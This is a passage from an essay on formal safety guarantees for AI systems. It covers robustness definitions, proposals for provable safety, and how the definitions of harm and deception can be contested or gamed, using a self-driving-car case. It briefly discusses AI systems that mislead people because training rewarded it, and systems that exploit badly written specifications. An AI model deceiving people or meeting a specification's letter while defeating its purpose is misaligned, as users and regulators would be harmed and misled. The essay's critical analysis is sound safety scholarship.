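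Deception by AI systems is a better candidate for open texture than the prisoner. A person who deceives somebody usually intends to, knows the truth and succeeds. People already had words for some exceptions, such as a failed attempt to deceive. But when a program misleads people because training rewarded the effect, it may be unclear whether the program has intentions or beliefs. Earlier use of *deceive* does not settle such cases, just as earlier use of *mother* did not settle the ones that reproductive technology created. The wider sense is arguably not new, since biologists already speak of deceptive signals in animals without assuming intentions. Even so, somebody who writes a rule against deceptive AI has to decide whether deception requires intention.

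### Robustness and proofs of safety

Some properties of AI systems, such as robustness, are much easier to define than causation, harm or deception. An image classifier is robust at an image x, within a distance ε, if changing the brightness of each pixel in x by at most ε never changes the classifier's answer. For example, a toy classifier for two-pixel images might report a stop sign whenever the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ is positive, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of the pixels. For x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is 0.9. If each pixel changes by at most 0.1, the score changes by at most 2 · 0.1 + 3 · 0.1 = 0.5, so the classifier still reports a stop sign. If each pixel can change by 0.2, the score can fall to −0.1 and the answer can change. Proofs about real networks have to track such limits through many layers.

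This definition settles every case once the classifier, the image and ε are given, but it covers much less than people mean by *safe*. Moving a camera slightly can change many pixels by more than ε, although a person would hardly see the difference. A classifier can also be robustly wrong, giving the same false answer for every nearby image. And recognizing the sign does not guarantee that the car will stop.

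*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes AI systems with three components. A world model describes how the system can affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had argued in 2023 that people could rely on AI systems they do not understand if the systems came with proofs that a simple program can check.

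In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson replied that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Applying a proof to the world requires a model and measurements detailed enough for the danger in question, and Dickson doubted that anyone would soon have these for the threats that matter most. Waismann's distinction between formal and material meaning concerns the same gap between symbols and the world. Axioms can fix how "injury" relates to other terms in a specification, but not what counts as an injury on a road.

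AI systems have since become very good at writing machine-checked proofs, which makes the verifier more realistic than it was in 2024. This progress does much less to prevent errors in formalizing the specification. A system that is good at finding proofs may also be good at finding ways to meet a badly written specification.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows for some uncertainty about specifications by letting a guarantee rest on several of them. A developer could therefore require a treatment to be harmless on both of the 2022 definitions. That may be too strict, since Treatment 1 passes on one and fails on the other. Combining definitions also helps only with those already written down, so it doesn't solve the problem of open texture. A developer could also define harm or deception very broadly, so that doubtful cases count as violations. But an assistant that had to avoid every statement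 that could leave anyone with a false belief would hardly be able to answer questions.

### Awkward cases after deployment

Lakatos's mathematicians could exclude an awkward solid, restrict the theorem or change the definition and look for a new proof. The same choices are available when a case casts doubt on a guarantee proved for an AI system, but people are using the system in the meantime. Beckers and colleagues describe a case that could raise such doubt. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead, which it will hit in eight seconds. Its manufacturer's standard gives drivers ten seconds to take over, so the car does not alert the driver, Bob. Instead, it steers into the safety fence, injuring him. His injuries would have been worse if it had done nothing. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have driven around the obstacle unharmed.

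Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the other car, and let the default be 1. In the manufacturer's model, the car can only steer into the fence or do nothing. Steering into the fence harmed Bob, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have been worse. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Suppose the manufacturer had used the two-option model to prove that its cars never strictly harm their drivers.

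*Restricting the guarantee* would mean promising this only when the car detects an obstacle at least ten seconds ahead. That promise would be accurate, and the old proof may still work. But cars will still detect some obstacles only eight seconds ahead, so drivers would have no guarantee in some of the situations where they most need one. Drivers would also have to know when the guarantee applies, which is harder for them than for a mathematician reading the conditions of a theorem. A restricted guarantee can still be useful. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) shows how to limit the average harm from a system that gives an expert a short list of possible answers. It counts harm only where the expert would have been right without help, and a hospital could rely on the limit if its experts behaved as the paper assumes.

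*Changing the definition and proving the guarantee again* means adding the third option. This addresses Bob's complaint directly, but it takes a lot of work. The new proof needs an empirical model of how drivers react to a sudden alert. If the existing car fails the new requirement, the manufacturer has to redesign it. Other results that relied on the old definition also need checking, as the lost theorem about single causes shows. In the meantime, the cars on the road have a guarantee that everyone knows to be inadequate, and people could be hurt, which was not a risk while mathematicians spent decades on the definition of a polyhedron. The SSH protocol was in a similar position after the 2009 attack, because the revised security definition and its proof came a year later.

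*Excluding the case* is the easiest option for the manufacturer, because the software and the proof stay as they are. The manufacturer can insist that alerting Bob was never an available action, since its own standard allows drivers ten seconds, but this leaves Bob to bear the harm. This is monster-barring, and it can also hide a design fault, because engineers have no reason to investigate an injury that does not count against the guarantee.

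A company that wants to pass a safety test could do this in advance, without a false statement or mathematical error. The manufacturer could set the default utility at 0.5, on the grounds that drivers in an emergency can expect minor injuries. Steering into the fence would then not harm Bob, even in the model with three options. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a diagnostic system misses an operable tumor and the patient dies. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, so one should compare the death only with outcomes possible under that policy. A developer accused of deception could similarly choose a definition that requires intention and deny that its system has intentions.

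A regulator can make this harder by fixing the variables, defaults and definition before the company designs its system. A program like Comparator, which rejects proofs that alter a trusted definition, can detect later changes. Neither precaution helps if the regulator accepted the company's preferred definition from the start. To detect that problem, somebody has to keep a record of everyone who is hurt, including people like Bob, whose injuries the specification does not count as harm.
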